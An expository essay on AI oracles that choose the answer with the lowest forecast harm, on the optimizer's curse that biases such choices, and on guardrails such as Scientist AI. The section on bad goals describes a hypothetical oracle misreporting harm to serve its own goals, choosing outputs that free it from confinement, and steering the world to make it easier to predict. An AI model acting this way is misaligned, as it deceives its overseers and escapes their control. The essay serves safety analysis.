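# The optimizer's curse in an oracle's forecasts of the harm its answers cause

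## An oracle that forecasts the harm of its own answers

An oracle AI is an artificial intelligence system that only answers questions. It has no robot arms, bank account or internet access of its own, so it affects the world only through people who read its answers. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) examined oracles as a way to use a very capable system without letting it direct events according to possibly flawed goals. It found that even this narrow kind of AI is quite hard to control. Part of the difficulty is that an oracle's answers can influence what people do.

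One response is to have the oracle predict how much harm each possible answer would cause, then give the answer with the lowest predicted harm. But the predictions contain errors, and choosing the lowest one tends to select an answer whose harm has been underestimated. Decision analysts call this the optimizer's curse. The option with the best estimate tends to turn out worse than estimated, even when each estimate is unbiased.

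### How an answer does harm

An oracle's answer can cause harm even if no one has bad intent. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, catalogued the ways in which true information can hurt people. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal pathogen. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. For example, the idea of making a bomb from a fission reaction may be all that a well-prepared developer needs. Even public information can create an attention hazard, because an adversary has countless possible ways to do harm and gains a great deal from a hint about which ones work. If an oracle ranks a country's weak points for its defenders, the same list would be useful to attackers.

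Answers also change what people believe. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, describe existing news aggregators as very weak manipulative oracles because they show readers stories that reinforce their views.

An answer can also cause harm through what people or software do with it. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) lists bioweapon design and tailored election propaganda among the things a user could extract from a question-answering system. It also describes a loop in which software repeatedly asks the system what an agent would do to reach some goal, then carries out the reply. Someone who builds this loop turns the oracle into an agent, possibly without meaning to.

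### The model

Take one question and a list of candidate answers $a_1, \dots, a_n$. The list may hold three drafts or three million. Let $L$ stand for the total harm in the world, in some single unit, over whatever period the designers care about. The true harm of an answer is then

$$h_i = \mathbb{E}[L \mid do(\text{release } a_i)] - \mathbb{E}[L \mid do(\text{no answer})].$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ is the expectation, an average over the ways things might turn out. The operator $do$ comes from causal inference and marks an intervention, in which someone sets the output to $a_i$ and leaves everything else alone. This differs from observing that an oracle chose $a_i$, because the choice may be evidence about the world. For example, an oracle's advice to evacuate a valley is evidence of a coming flood, but the advice does not cause the flood, so the flood should not count toward the harm of the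 advice.

The forecaster is the part of the oracle that predicts these consequences. It supplies an estimate $\hat h_i$, the predicted harm, with an error $e_i = \hat h_i - h_i$ that is negative when the forecaster underestimates. The harm-minimizing rule releases the answer with the smallest estimate:

$$i^* = \arg\min_i \hat h_i.$$

The rule uses only the estimates. Nobody observes $h_i$ at the moment of choice, and often nobody can observe it afterwards, because nobody sees what would have happened without the answer.

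Abstaining, or giving no answer, has a harm of zero by construction. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) use the same baseline in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, where they compare the predicted odds of a designated harmful event if the system releases an answer with the odds if it withholds one. (They use log-odds, while the model above uses expected harm. If $L$ records only whether the event happens, both measures put the candidates in the same order.) Abstaining can still be dangerous. If someone asks for the antidote to a poison that a child has just swallowed, the child may die without an answer, and a good answer has a large negative $h_i$. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues assume a setting in which withholding is the conservative option, and they say that other settings need separate analysis.

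The model handles one question at a time and treats earlier answers as part of the background, but the true harm of an answer depends on which answers have already been released. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine designers who trust no message longer than 5 bits, so they ask two oracles for 5 bits each. Each half is safe on its own, but together they form a 10-bit message that nobody has vetted.

### Why the rule needs a usefulness requirement

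Suppose a chemical company asks for a cheaper way to make a solvent. The forecaster predicts 5 units of harm for route A, 3 for route B and 2 for route C, counting plant accidents, toxic waste and the chance that someone adapts the process for a weapon. Silence is chosen because it scores 0. The same would happen with almost any practical question, because almost any substantive answer could lead to some harm. Armstrong and O'Rourke run into the same problem with a different design, in which operators switch the oracle off before anyone sees its answer. That oracle has no reason to manipulate anyone or to be helpful.

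Striking silence from the list does not solve this. The reply "consult a process engineer" might score 0.1, and the rule would then give that reply to everybody. Designers need a usefulness requirement, a test separate from the harm forecast that a candidate must pass before the rule compares it with the others. If $u_i$ is the usefulness of an answer and $u_{\min}$ the bar, the rule becomes

$$i^* = \arg\min_{i \,:\, u_i \ge u_{\min}} \hat h_i.$$

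In the example only the three routes pass, and the company receives route C.

Raising the bar for usefulness probably makes the forecaster's job harder, because it first removes bland replies, whose effects the forecaster has most reason to know well, and leaves the detailed and novel answers. Designers could instead keep silence as an option alongside the useful answers, but then the oracle would give an answer only when $\hat h_i$ is below zero, meaning that the forecaster expects the answer to prevent harm on balance. That rule might suit a medical adviser, but it would leave the solvent question unanswered.

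### Forecasting the world in which the answer is out

The first expectation in the definition of $h_i$ concerns a world in which people have the answer. Predicting that world is a different task from predicting what would have happened without it. Researchers use the term performative prediction for forecasts that influence what they forecast. *Performative Prediction* (2023) recounts that the economist Oskar Morgenstern believed this influence invalidated economic forecasting altogether.

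In Armstrong and O'Rourke's toy example, a small neural network forecasts the profits of 26 fictional companies, and investors and consumers react to its forecasts. A company's actual profit is 70% of what it would have been without a forecast, plus 60% of the published figure. If a company would have made a profit of 6 and the oracle publishes 6, the company makes $0.7 \times 6 + 0.6 \times 6 = 7.8$, so the forecast is wrong because people reacted to it. To account for the effect of publication, the forecast $p$ must satisfy $p = 4.2 + 0.6p$, which gives 10.5.

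For their purposes, Armstrong and O'Rourke wanted the oracle to answer 6. Their counterfactual oracle is rewarded only in the rare episodes when its output stays hidden and an automatic system checks it against what happens. It therefore predicts what will happen if nobody reads its answer, and it gets no reward for influencing readers.

A harm forecast of that kind would be useless for the harm-minimizing rule. If nobody reads the answer, all answers have the same consequences, so every $\hat h_i$ is zero and a recipe for a solvent gets the same forecast as a recipe for nerve gas. The harm forecast therefore has to be conditional on release, even when the answer itself is not. Bengio and colleagues propose this split in their 2025 paper. One instance of the system answers as though its output had no influence on the world, and another assesses, without altering the answer, whether revealing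 it might cause harm.

Unlike the profit forecasts, the harm forecasts are not circular if they stay inside the system, because $\hat h_i$ estimates the effect of publishing $a_i$ and nobody outside reads $\hat h_i$ itself.

An accurate answer can still be harmful. Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proves that one can always predict social events accurately and efficiently, regardless of how the predictions influence the events, and shows that such predictions are often undesirable. The figure of 10.5 is perfectly accurate once published, but publishing it inflates the company's profits by 75%, and only the harm forecast covers whatever harm that does.

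### Bad goals, bad rewards and honest errors

Much of the worry about oracles is that they might have goals of their own and pursue them through their answers, which users act on. In the model, such an oracle could report a low $\hat h_i$ for whichever answer served its goals. In the worst case that Armstrong and O'Rourke assume, the oracle gets the highest possible reward for escaping its confinement, at least one output leads to escape, and a sufficiently intelligent oracle picks that output.

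A training process can also reward an oracle for steering events although no one has given it a harmful goal. Rubi and Johannes, in *Underspecification of Oracle AI*, consider a system that developers score on the accuracy of its predictions. Such a system can improve its score by making the world easier to predict. They regard this as potentially very dangerous, since the most predictable worlds may be ones in which all humans are dead. The remedy lies in the training signal. The counterfactual oracle removes the reward for influencing readers, and LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* sets out a broader requirement, consequence-invariance, under which no part of the training signal may depend on the downstream effects of the system's outputs. (LawZero is the organization developing the design.)

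Suppose the designers have built a forecaster that has no goals, was never rewarded in training for affecting the world, and reports exactly what it computes. It still makes errors, because data and computing time are finite. Route C may have scored 2 because it is the safest way to make the solvent. Or its true harm may be 8, and the forecaster missed this because it had almost no data on one of the by-products. The rule releases route C in both cases. In the second case, the search for a low score has found one that is too low, even though nobody has deceived anybody. The same search can also select illegible answers, those whose consequences the forecaster cannot model at all.

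An honest oracle is therefore still subject to the optimizer's curse. Bengio and colleagues' 2026 paper defines an honest predictor as calibrated and non-strategic, but allows that it can be mistaken because of insufficient data, a bad prior or too little computation. The paper's safety argument explicitly excludes harm from honest, uncoordinated mistakes.

### Scientist AI

The most developed proposal for an oracle of this sort is Scientist AI, which Bengio and colleagues outlined in 2025 as an alternative to building autonomous agents. It has two components. A world model generates causal theories that explain the available data and assigns each theory a probability based on its simplicity and its fit with the data. An inference machine uses these weighted theories to estimate the probability of an answer to a given question. The system keeps no memory between queries and has no goals.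 Bengio and colleagues liken it to earlier work on oracles.

One intended use of Scientist AI is as a guardrail that checks its own answers and the actions of other AI systems before they can affect the world. Because rules in ordinary language are ambiguous, the guardrail first works out the plausible interpretations of a safety specification. It then estimates the probability that a proposed action or answer violates at least one of them, and blocks the output if that probability exceeds a threshold. The short-term plan is to adapt existing language models. In the long term, the system would be trained from scratch so that it does not pick up human-like drives by imitating human text.

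In LawZero's worked example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would yield at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin, and the predictor estimates a 55% chance. Before releasing that figure, the system estimates how likely a designated harm would be if the user saw it and if the user got no prediction. Releasing the figure has a 30% chance of causing the harm, so the system withholds it.

*AI Safety* (September 2026) still uses the idea. It places Scientist AI inside a larger safety architecture, where a deployment layer compares Scientist AI's predictions with predefined thresholds before permitting an action.

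A threshold is weaker than the harm-minimizing rule because it vetoes individual answers without ranking them. The rule is therefore an extreme version of the proposal, but it takes only a small change to get there. Bengio and colleagues wrote in 2025 that where some interpretations of a policy suggest harm, the guardrail "can point towards the safest option". Under the 2026 paper's proposal, the software around the predictor may prefer, among several coherent candidates, the one with the lower predicted probability of harm. A developer who generates a thousand useful drafts, runs each through the guardrail and keeps the one with the lowest predicted probability of harm has implemented the full harm-minimizing rule.

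## Why the answer with the lowest predicted harm is worse than predicted

Suppose the developer's thousand drafts would all do the same harm. A forecaster that makes random errors would still give them different scores, and the lowest score would go to the draft whose harm it underestimated most. Real drafts differ in harm, but random errors still affect which one gets the lowest score, so that score underestimates the draft's harm on average.

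Building contractors have the same problem. If several firms estimate the cost of a job and the lowest bid wins, the winner has very likely underestimated the cost and may lose money on the contract. Economists call this the winner's curse. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) described and named the version in which a single decision maker compares estimates of several options.

### The derivation

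Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer’s Curse*, gives a short proof for someone who picks the option with the highest estimated value. Turned round for harm, the proof needs three assumptions:

1. The list of candidates, with true harms $h_1, \dots, h_n$, does not depend on the forecaster's errors.
2. Each estimate is unbiased. If the forecaster could repeat its work many times with fresh errors, its estimates for an answer would average out to that answer's true harm, so $\mathbb{E}[\hat h_i \mid h_1, \dots, h_n] = h_i$.
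3. The rule always releases the answer with the smallest estimate.

Let $a_b$ be the answer with the least true harm. The winner has the lowest estimate on the list, so its estimate cannot be higher than the estimate for $a_b$, whatever errors the forecaster makes. Averaging over those errors and applying the second assumption to $a_b$ gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat h_{i^*}] \le \mathbb{E}[\hat h_b] = h_b.$$

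The released answer also cannot do less harm than the least harmful answer on the list, so $h_b \le h_{i^*}$ in every case and therefore on average. Putting the two together,

$$\mathbb{E}[\hat h_{i^*}] \le h_b \le \mathbb{E}[h_{i^*}].$$

On average, then, the prediction for the released answer is no higher than the true harm of the best answer, and the true harm of the released answer is no lower. The distance between the two ends is the average underestimate, and it has two parts:

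$$\mathbb{E}[h_{i^*} - \hat h_{i^*}] = \underbrace{\big(\mathbb{E}[h_{i^*}] - h_b\big)}_{\text{extra harm}} + \underbrace{\big(h_b - \mathbb{E}[\hat h_{i^*}]\big)}_{\text{false promise}}.$$

The extra harm is what people suffer because an error made the rule choose a worse answer. The false promise is the amount by which the lowest forecast falls below the actual harm of the best available answer. Exact ties aside, the underestimate is zero only if errors never push another answer's estimate below that of $a_b$.

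The proof does not require the errors to be independent, equally large or normally distributed. But its result holds only on average, and on a particular question the released answer may well cause less harm than predicted.

Each assumption can fail. If the developer has already trained the model that writes the drafts to get low harm scores, the list of candidates depends on the forecaster's errors. The candidates then already have estimates that are too low, and choosing among them adds a further error. A blind spot breaks the second assumption because it also makes the estimates too low on average, even before selection. Smith and Winkler's remedy deliberately changes the second assumption by using Bayesian methods to pull the estimates toward prior expectations.

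### How large the underestimate is

Smith and Winkler illustrate the effect with two options of equal value. Similarly, suppose two answers would cause equal harm, and the forecast for each is equally likely to be one unit too low or one unit too high. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one forecast is too low, in which case the answer chosen for its low forecast will cause more harm than predicted. In the other 25% of cases, both forecasts are too high. On average, the chosen answer's forecast is half a unit below its true harm.

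If the two errors always go the same way, the winning forecast is too low half the time and too high half the time, so its average error is zero. Errors that all candidates share therefore do not contribute to the curse. In the solvent example, a wrong figure for how well the plant contains spills would raise or lower the forecasts for all three routes together, so it would not help any one of them win. Negatively correlated errors, by contrast, make the curse worse.

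When the errors are normally distributed, the size of the effect depends on their standard deviation, which measures how large a typical error is. Smith and Winkler consider three options that all have a true value of zero and give each an independent, unbiased estimate with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is on average 0.85 too high. This error grows in proportion to the standard deviation, so with three equally harmful answers, the lowest harm forecast is on average too low by 85% of the standard deviation, whatever the unit of harm. The figure rises to 103% with four answers and 154% with ten.

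Equal options are in a sense the worst case, because even perfect estimates could not tell them apart. Smith and Winkler therefore also moved the three true values apart, to $-\Delta$, 0 and $\Delta$, and kept the noise at 1. Their published figures for this case were wrong because of an error in the simulation, which a consultant named Tim Nieman brought to their attention. Smith and Winkler's *Correction* (2007) gives the right ones:

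| Separation $\Delta$ | Expected disappointment, as first published | Corrected | Probability of choosing the best option |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.33 |
| 1 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.73 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.21 | 0.92 |
| 3 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.98 |

The wrong figures still circulate, for example in Ben-Haim's lecture notes. They make the curse seem to fade as soon as the options differ noticeably. According to the corrected table, if three answers have true harms of 2, 3 and 4 and the noise is 1, the rule picks the least harmful answer 73% of the time, but the predicted harm of the chosen answer is still too low by 0.54 on average.

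### More candidates

A person comparing business plans might look at three or ten, but an oracle can generate thousands of candidate answers, and the underestimate grows with the number of candidates. Let $\kappa_n$ be the expected maximum of $n$ independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, so that the expected minimum is $-\kappa_n$ by symmetry. If $n$ answers have the same true harm and their predictions have independent normal errors with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$, the lowest prediction is on average $\kappa_n \sigma$ too low.

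No exact general formula for $\kappa_n$ exists, but Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues (2024), in *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*, offer one that works for lists of 2 to 100 million:

$$\kappa_n \approx \big(0.2069 \, \ln(\ln n) + 0.942\big)^4.$$

It gives about 1.5 for 10 candidates, 2.5 for 100, 3.2 for 1,000 and 4.9 for a million. The smaller values can be checked against *Calculating the expected range of normal samples* (2026), which puts the expected distance between the highest and lowest of 100 draws at 5.015. Half of that is about 2.5, which matches the value for 100 candidates.

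The underestimate grows slowly with the number of candidates, $n$. *Calculating The Gaussian Expected Maximum* gives the upper bound $\sqrt{2 \ln n}$, which rises less with each tenfold increase in $n$. But it is easier to generate more candidates than to make the forecasts more accurate. Going from ten candidates to a million multiplies the underestimate by about 3.2, so the developer would have to cut the forecaster's noise by more than two thirds to keep the underestimate the same.

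These figures are for independent errors. If a million drafts are all small rewordings of five chemical routes, they share most of their errors, and the underestimate might be little larger than for five drafts. The full effect requires a list of really different answers, which a developer who wants useful answers to hard questions has good reason to generate.

### A wrong forecast and a wrong choice

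The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse lies in the naive estimate and not in the decision, which may still be right even if the forecast is too optimistic.

For the harm-minimizing rule this is true when the candidates are of a similar kind and the forecaster is equally noisy about all of them. Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a formula that separates the real improvement from the luck. It has the same form as an equation that animal breeders use to work out how much of a prize parent's advantage will show up in its offspring. Suppose the true harms of the candidates follow a normal distribution with standard deviation $s$, and the forecaster adds independent normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma$. The predictions then have a standard deviation of $\sqrt{s^2 + \sigma^2}$, so the lowest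 of them is on average $\kappa_n \sqrt{s^2 + \sigma^2}$ below the mean. Only a fraction of that advantage is real:

$$\frac{s^2}{s^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

With 100 candidates and $s = \sigma = 1$, the chosen answer's predicted harm is about 3.5 units below the average candidate's, but its true harm is only about 1.8 units below, so half of the apparent improvement is luck. The chosen answer still has the lowest expected harm of any candidate given the predictions, and adding more candidates lowers its expected harm further.

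These errors can still matter when estimates are combined. Gelman recalls work with Rogard and Lu on decision trees with many branches, each offering two options. Choosing the option with the higher estimated payoff at each branch is sensible, but averaging those estimates overstates the value of the whole tree. An oracle's operators would make the same mistake if they added up the predicted harm of every answer it released in a year. Suppose the oracle answers 10,000 questions, each with ten equally harmful candidates and independent noise of 0.2. The predictions are too low by about 0.31 per question on average, so the year's total harm is about 3,100 units higher than their sum. The errors do not cancel because selecting the lowest prediction makes the estimate for each question too low on average.

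But when the forecaster is much noisier about some answers than about others, an extremely low harm prediction can be a sign that the prediction is unreliable. Denrell and Liu (2012) model a similar effect in human performance in *Top performers are not the most impressive when extreme performance indicates unreliability*. As *A normative theory of luck* explains their model, exceptional success tends to occur where early success reinforces itself, so early luck can overwhelm merit. The most successful people are therefore likely to come from those settings, and past a certain point more success can be a sign of less merit.

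Even equal noise is not enough if the errors have a long tail, with very large errors much more common than under a normal distribution. Denrell, Liu and Le Mens (2017), in *When More Selection is Worse*, simulated an industry of 50 firms. Half of all entrants have high skill (1) and half have low skill (0), and a firm's performance is its skill plus luck that never changes. In every period, new firms replace the worst-performing 10%. With normally distributed luck, the share of skilled firms keeps rising. With long-tailed luck, it rises at first, then falls almost to its starting level of 50%, because only firms with extreme performance survive in the long run, and extreme performance is weak evidence of skill. When each firm's luck is redrawn every period, the share of skilled firms rises under both distributions.

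The same calculation works for harm. Suppose half the candidates have a true harm of 0 and half have a true harm of 1, and the errors come from the long-tailed distribution in that simulation. An answer with a predicted harm of $-0.6$ has about a 72% probability of being harmless. That probability falls to 55% at a prediction of $-9$ and is barely above 50% at $-99$. If the errors were instead normal with a standard deviation of 1, an answer with a prediction of $-9$ would almost certainly be harmless. A forecaster might have long-tailed errors if, for example, it occasionally misreads the toxicity of a compound by a factor of a thousand. It would then be better to pick an answer with a moderately low prediction than the one with the lowest.

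### Two hundred answers to one question

Unequal noise can make the rule favor more harmful answers, as the following example shows. The chemical company asks for its cheaper solvent, and 200 candidate answers pass the usefulness requirement. A hundred are variations on established processes, each with a true harm of 1 and forecast noise of 0.2. The other hundred use new catalysts with little data, each with a true harm of 3 and forecast noise of 1.5. The estimates are all unbiased, with independent, normally distributed errors. The harm scale is unbounded, so predictions can fall below zero.

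Since $\kappa_{100}$ is about 2.5, the expected lowest prediction among the well-understood answers is

$$1 - 2.51 \times 0.2 \approx 0.50,$$

and among the poorly understood answers it is

$$3 - 2.51 \times 1.5 \approx -0.76.$$

A poorly understood answer has the lowest predicted harm about 99% of the time. The company therefore receives an answer that the forecaster rates as mildly beneficial but that does three times as much harm as the established processes would. The forecaster underestimates the harm by about 3.7 units on average. About 2.0 of these units are the extra harm people suffer because the company didn't receive an established process, and about 1.8 are a predicted improvement over the established processes that never occurs.

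Picking one of the 200 answers at random gives a lower expected harm than the harm-minimizing rule, 2 compared with 2.98.

The result depends on how many candidates the oracle considers:

| Candidates of each kind | Expected lowest prediction, well understood | Expected lowest prediction, poorly understood | Chance that a poorly understood answer wins | Expected true harm of the released answer |
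|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 3.00 | 9% | 1.19 |
| 10 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 47% | 1.95 |
| 100 | 0.50 | −0.76 | 99% | 2.98 |
| 1,000 | 0.35 | −1.86 | over 99.9% | 3.00 |

The rule works well with one candidate of each kind. With ten of each, the expected lowest predictions of the two groups are about equal, and with more than ten, the poorly understood group's is lower because its predictions are noisier. The switch happens when $\kappa_n$ times the difference in noise exceeds the difference in true harm. Here the difference in noise is 1.3 and the difference in harm is 2, so $\kappa_n$ has to exceed 1.54, which is its value for ten candidates. A longer search lowers the predicted harm in every row of the table and raises the true harm.

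Letting the oracle choose silence, which has a predicted harm of zero, hardly helps. With a hundred poorly understood candidates, at least one has a predicted harm below zero about 90% of the time. A well-understood answer would need an error of five standard deviations for its predicted harm to fall below zero, so the option of silence excludes the established processes but not the new catalysts.

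Hu and Tang work out a case in which a single candidate has to beat a baseline. Translated into harm, an answer has a true harm of 1, and the only alternative is silence, which counts as zero harm. The oracle's prediction of the answer's harm is unbiased, with noise of standard deviation 1. The oracle releases the answer only when the prediction falls below zero, which happens about 16% of the time. On those occasions the prediction averages about $-0.5$, which is 1.5 units too low, even though the oracle had only one answer to consider.

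The outcome would be the same even if the forecaster correctly reported the noise of every estimate, because the rule uses only $\hat h_i$. The figures depend on the harm scale being unbounded. If the forecaster instead predicted the probability of a disaster, an answer with a true probability of 1% could not receive an estimate more than one percentage point below the truth, because probabilities cannot be negative.

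### A test on models that rewrite their own instructions

Nobody can check the released answers in these examples against their true harm, but a related problem does allow a check. Some language-model systems try to improve themselves by proposing changes to their own instructions, scoring each version on a small set of test questions, and keeping the best one if it beats the current version. Hu and Tang measured how much the scores used to make this choice overstate the improvement.

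In Hu and Tang's main experiment, small Qwen models with 1.5 or 7 billion parameters rewrote their own instructions. In each round, the model received its current instructions, a description of the task and four examples of its failures, and wrote four new versions. The loop scored these on a selection set of 16, 64 or 256 items, which it reused in every round. Hu and Tang also tested performance on 600 held-out items. The tasks were sorting questions by type (TREC), recognizing what a bank's customer wants (Banking77) and solving school math problems (GSM8K). The researchers wrote down their hypotheses before the runs and ran each of four combinations of model and task with eight random seeds.

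The final score on the selection set exceeded held-out accuracy by 13 to 20 percentage points with 16 selection items, and by 1 to 5 points with 256. On Banking77, the 16-item loops showed an apparent improvement of 12.5 points, although the instructions had become very slightly worse. More items also led to better instructions on TREC, where the smaller model's real gain rose from 13.7 to 24.2 points, but they made no detectable difference on GSM8K.

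The theory predicted the size of the effect fairly well on average. For changes that a loop accepted in its first round, before it had reused any items, the average overstatement was 9.1 points with 16 items, against a predicted 9.0, and 3.2 points with 64 items, against a predicted 3.8. The agreement was much weaker within single settings. On Banking77 with 16 items, the overstatement was 12.9 points against a predicted 7.0, though that comparison included only a handful of accepted changes.

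Hu and Tang found the same pattern in GEPA, an existing program that evolves instructions and returns the version with the best validation score. They ran it with a newer Qwen model. With 16 validation items and a budget of 1,000 scoring calls, the gains in percentage points were as follows:

| Task | Gain on the 16 validation items | Gain on 600 held-out items |
|---|---|---|
| TREC | 38.8 | 19.2 |
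| Banking77 | 18.8 | 1.2 |
| GSM8K | 6.2 | −0.9 |

Where GEPA's overstatement was large, it was 1.1 to 1.9 times what the formula predicts. Hu and Tang point out that GEPA builds its pool of candidates by selecting on the same validation items. This violates the first assumption in the derivation and makes the curse worse than calculated for a fixed list.

The experiments are good evidence that selection inflates scores in real systems by about as much as simple theory predicts. They apply only in part to an oracle, because choosing a change to a model differs from choosing an answer. The main difference is that Hu and Tang could measure the true gain. Scoring the first and the latest instructions on just 64 fresh items removed the average bias in a loop's reported gain and cut the typical error from 15.5 to 5.7 points. An oracle's operators cannot measure the harm an answer causes before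 they release it. Operators can also restore old instructions when new ones disappoint, but they cannot take back an answer that people have read.

The loop and the oracle also use different standards of comparison. In the loop, a new version has to beat the current one, whose score is inflated because it won partly by luck on the same items. Hu and Tang suggest that this may make the loop less likely to accept further bad changes. With 16 items, changes that replaced an earlier winner overstated their gain by 5.2 points, compared with 9.7 in the theory for fresh items. An oracle lacks this protection because it compares its answers with silence, whose harm is zero by definition. It does reuse its forecaster, so an error that favours one kind of answer will favour it again whenever someone asks a similar question.

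The loops also compare similar options, since all four rewrites in a round are versions of the same instructions and are scored on the same items. Hu and Tang's model treats these scores as equally noisy, and none of the more cautious acceptance rules they tried reliably beat keeping the version with the best score. An oracle's harm forecasts may not be equally noisy, because its answers to a hard practical question can include both a process with fifty years of accident records and one that no factory has ever run.

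## Whether a well-calibrated Bayesian forecaster avoids the error

The harm-minimizing rule has so far taken every estimate at face value. A Bayesian forecaster would instead start from a prior, a probability distribution for how harmful an answer of a given kind is likely to be, and update it using the estimate. The mean of the updated distribution, called the posterior, is the natural figure to use as predicted harm. If the posterior is correct, the answer with the lowest posterior mean will on average do exactly as much harm as predicted, no matter how many answers are compared or how noisy the estimates are. On this view, a competent forecaster would avoid the optimizer's curse.

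### The proof

Let $D$ stand for everything the forecaster has to go on, including the question, the candidates and the raw estimates $\hat h_1, \dots, \hat h_n$. Let $\tilde h_i = \mathbb{E}[h_i \mid D]$ be the posterior mean for answer $a_i$, and let the rule release the answer with the smallest $\tilde h_i$. Then

$$\mathbb{E}[h_{i^*} - \tilde h_{i^*} \mid D] = \mathbb{E}[h_{i^*} \mid D] - \tilde h_{i^*} = 0,$$

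$$\mathbb{E}[h_{i^*} - \tilde h_{i^*}] = \mathbb{E}\big[\,\mathbb{E}[h_{i^*} - \tilde h_{i^*} \mid D]\,\big] = 0.$$

The first line holds because $D$ determines which answer is selected, and that answer's posterior mean is by definition its expected harm given $D$. The second line averages over all the evidence the forecaster might have had.

*Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives a version of this proof and adds that the Bayesian choice is at least as good as the naive one. Given $D$, the winner has the lowest expected harm on the list, so no other rule that uses the same information can do better on average.

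This is compatible with the earlier proof that unbiased estimates lead to an underestimate, because the two proofs use different senses of "unbiased". In the earlier proof, the raw estimates were unbiased because, for any given true harm, they averaged out to that harm. A posterior mean is unbiased if the true harms average out to it across all cases where the forecaster would have the same evidence. Smith and Winkler argue that the second sense is the right one for a decision, because the decision-maker knows the estimates but not the true values.

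### Shrinkage

Smith and Winkler therefore recommend combining each estimate with a prior before choosing. Suppose the prior is normal with mean $m$ and standard deviation $s$, and the estimate for $a_i$ has normal noise with standard deviation $\sigma_i$. Bayes' rule then gives

$$\tilde h_i = w_i \hat h_i + (1 - w_i)\, m, \qquad w_i = \frac{s^2}{s^2 + \sigma_i^2}.$$

The posterior mean lies between the raw estimate and the prior mean $m$. A noisier estimate gets a smaller weight $w_i$ and moves further toward $m$. Statisticians call this shrinkage. Hu and Tang's formula uses the same weight to separate real improvement from luck, so with a correct prior, shrinkage removes on average just the part of the winner's apparent advantage that is due to luck.

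If all the estimates are equally noisy and share a prior, shrinkage corrects the forecast without changing the order of the estimates. If some are noisier than others, it can also change which answer ranks first.

### The solvent question again

Suppose the forecaster uses one prior, with mean 1 and standard deviation 1, for all 200 solvent answers, both the 100 established processes (true harm 1, noise 0.2) and the 100 new catalysts (true harm 3, noise 1.5). This prior would be reasonable for someone whose experience comes mostly from established processes.

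The weights are 0.96 for the established processes and 0.31 for the new catalysts. The best raw estimates, 0.50 and −0.76, therefore become

$$1 + 0.96 \times (0.50 - 1) \approx 0.52 \quad \text{and} \quad 1 + 0.31 \times (-0.76 - 1) \approx 0.46.$$

Shrinkage removes most of the new catalysts' false advantage, but they still win narrowly.

| Prior | Best established process | Best new catalyst | Chance that a new catalyst wins | Expected true harm |
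|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (raw estimates) | 0.50 | −0.76 | 99% | 2.98 |
| Mean 1 for both kinds | 0.52 | 0.46 | 59% | 2.2 |
| Mean 1 for established, 3 for new | 0.52 | 1.84 | practically zero | 1.0 |

With the shared prior, the released answer has an average predicted harm of about 0.4 and an average true harm of about 2.2. The underestimate falls from 3.7 units to about 1.8, but the rule still does slightly worse than picking an answer at random, which gives an average harm of 2. The rule does even worse with a longer search. With 1,000 candidates of each kind, the lowest posterior means are about 0.38 and 0.12.

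If the forecaster has a separate prior for each kind, with the right mean and a standard deviation of 1, the company almost always gets an established process rather than a new catalyst. Even then, the predicted harm is 0.52 and the true harm is 1. The priors are too wide, because harm does not vary within each kind in this example. With fully correct priors, which would have no spread, the forecaster would ignore the estimates and predict a harm of 1 for established processes and 3 for new catalysts.

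### What the proof takes for granted

The proof averages over the forecaster's own probabilities. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* shows why this matters using a very flat prior. Under such a prior, $w_i$ is close to 1, so a Bayesian forecaster makes almost the same choice and prediction as a naive one. The proof still gives the Bayesian an expected error of zero, because the prior implies that the true harms are so far apart that noise would rarely change the winner. If the true harms are in fact close together, the Bayesian underestimates the winner's harm just as the naive forecaster does. According to the essay, people's priors are usually flatter than the truth because they reflect ignorance, so some of the bias normally remains.

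The size of the remaining error is easy to work out when all the estimates are equally noisy. Suppose the true harms come from a normal distribution with mean $m_0$ and standard deviation $s_0$, while the forecaster uses $m$ and $s$. Write $w$ for the weight it uses and $w_0$ for the correct one. The average underestimate is

$$\mathbb{E}[h_{i^*} - \tilde h_{i^*}] = (1 - w)(m_0 - m) + \kappa_n\,(w - w_0)\sqrt{s_0^2 + \sigma^2}.$$

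The first term comes from a wrong prior mean and does not depend on the number of candidates. The second comes from shrinking too little and grows with the number of candidates through $\kappa_n$. For example, let $s_0 = \sigma = 1$, and suppose the forecaster has the right mean but believes the standard deviation of harms is twice its true value. It then uses a weight of 0.8 instead of the correct 0.5, and its prediction of the winner's harm is about 1.1 units too low with 100 candidates and about 2.1 too low with a million. A forecaster that shrinks too much predicts too much harm.

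The proof also requires exact updating. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge in their 2026 paper that exact Bayesian inference is typically intractable, so Scientist AI's predictor can only approximate the posterior. The approximation errors then cause the same bias as noise in the raw estimates. If a thousand answers have the same exact posterior mean and the computed values have independent normal errors with a standard deviation of 0.1, the lowest computed value is about 0.32 too low. The forecaster could shrink the computed values too, but it would need a prior for those errors, and it could again only approximate the result.

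The third premise is realizability, the assumption that the true account of the world is among the theories the forecaster considers. If this assumption is false, more data will favour whichever theory fits best overall, and that theory can still be badly wrong about a few unusual answers.

### Calibration on average and calibration on the winner

A developer might try to avoid these questions by testing whether the forecaster is calibrated. A forecaster is calibrated if, at every level of predicted harm, the average true harm equals the prediction. Calibration in this strict sense still holds after selection if the candidates are independent draws from the population in which the forecaster is calibrated. The other candidates then provide no information about an answer's harm beyond its own prediction, so a selected answer with a predicted harm of 2 still has an expected harm of 2.

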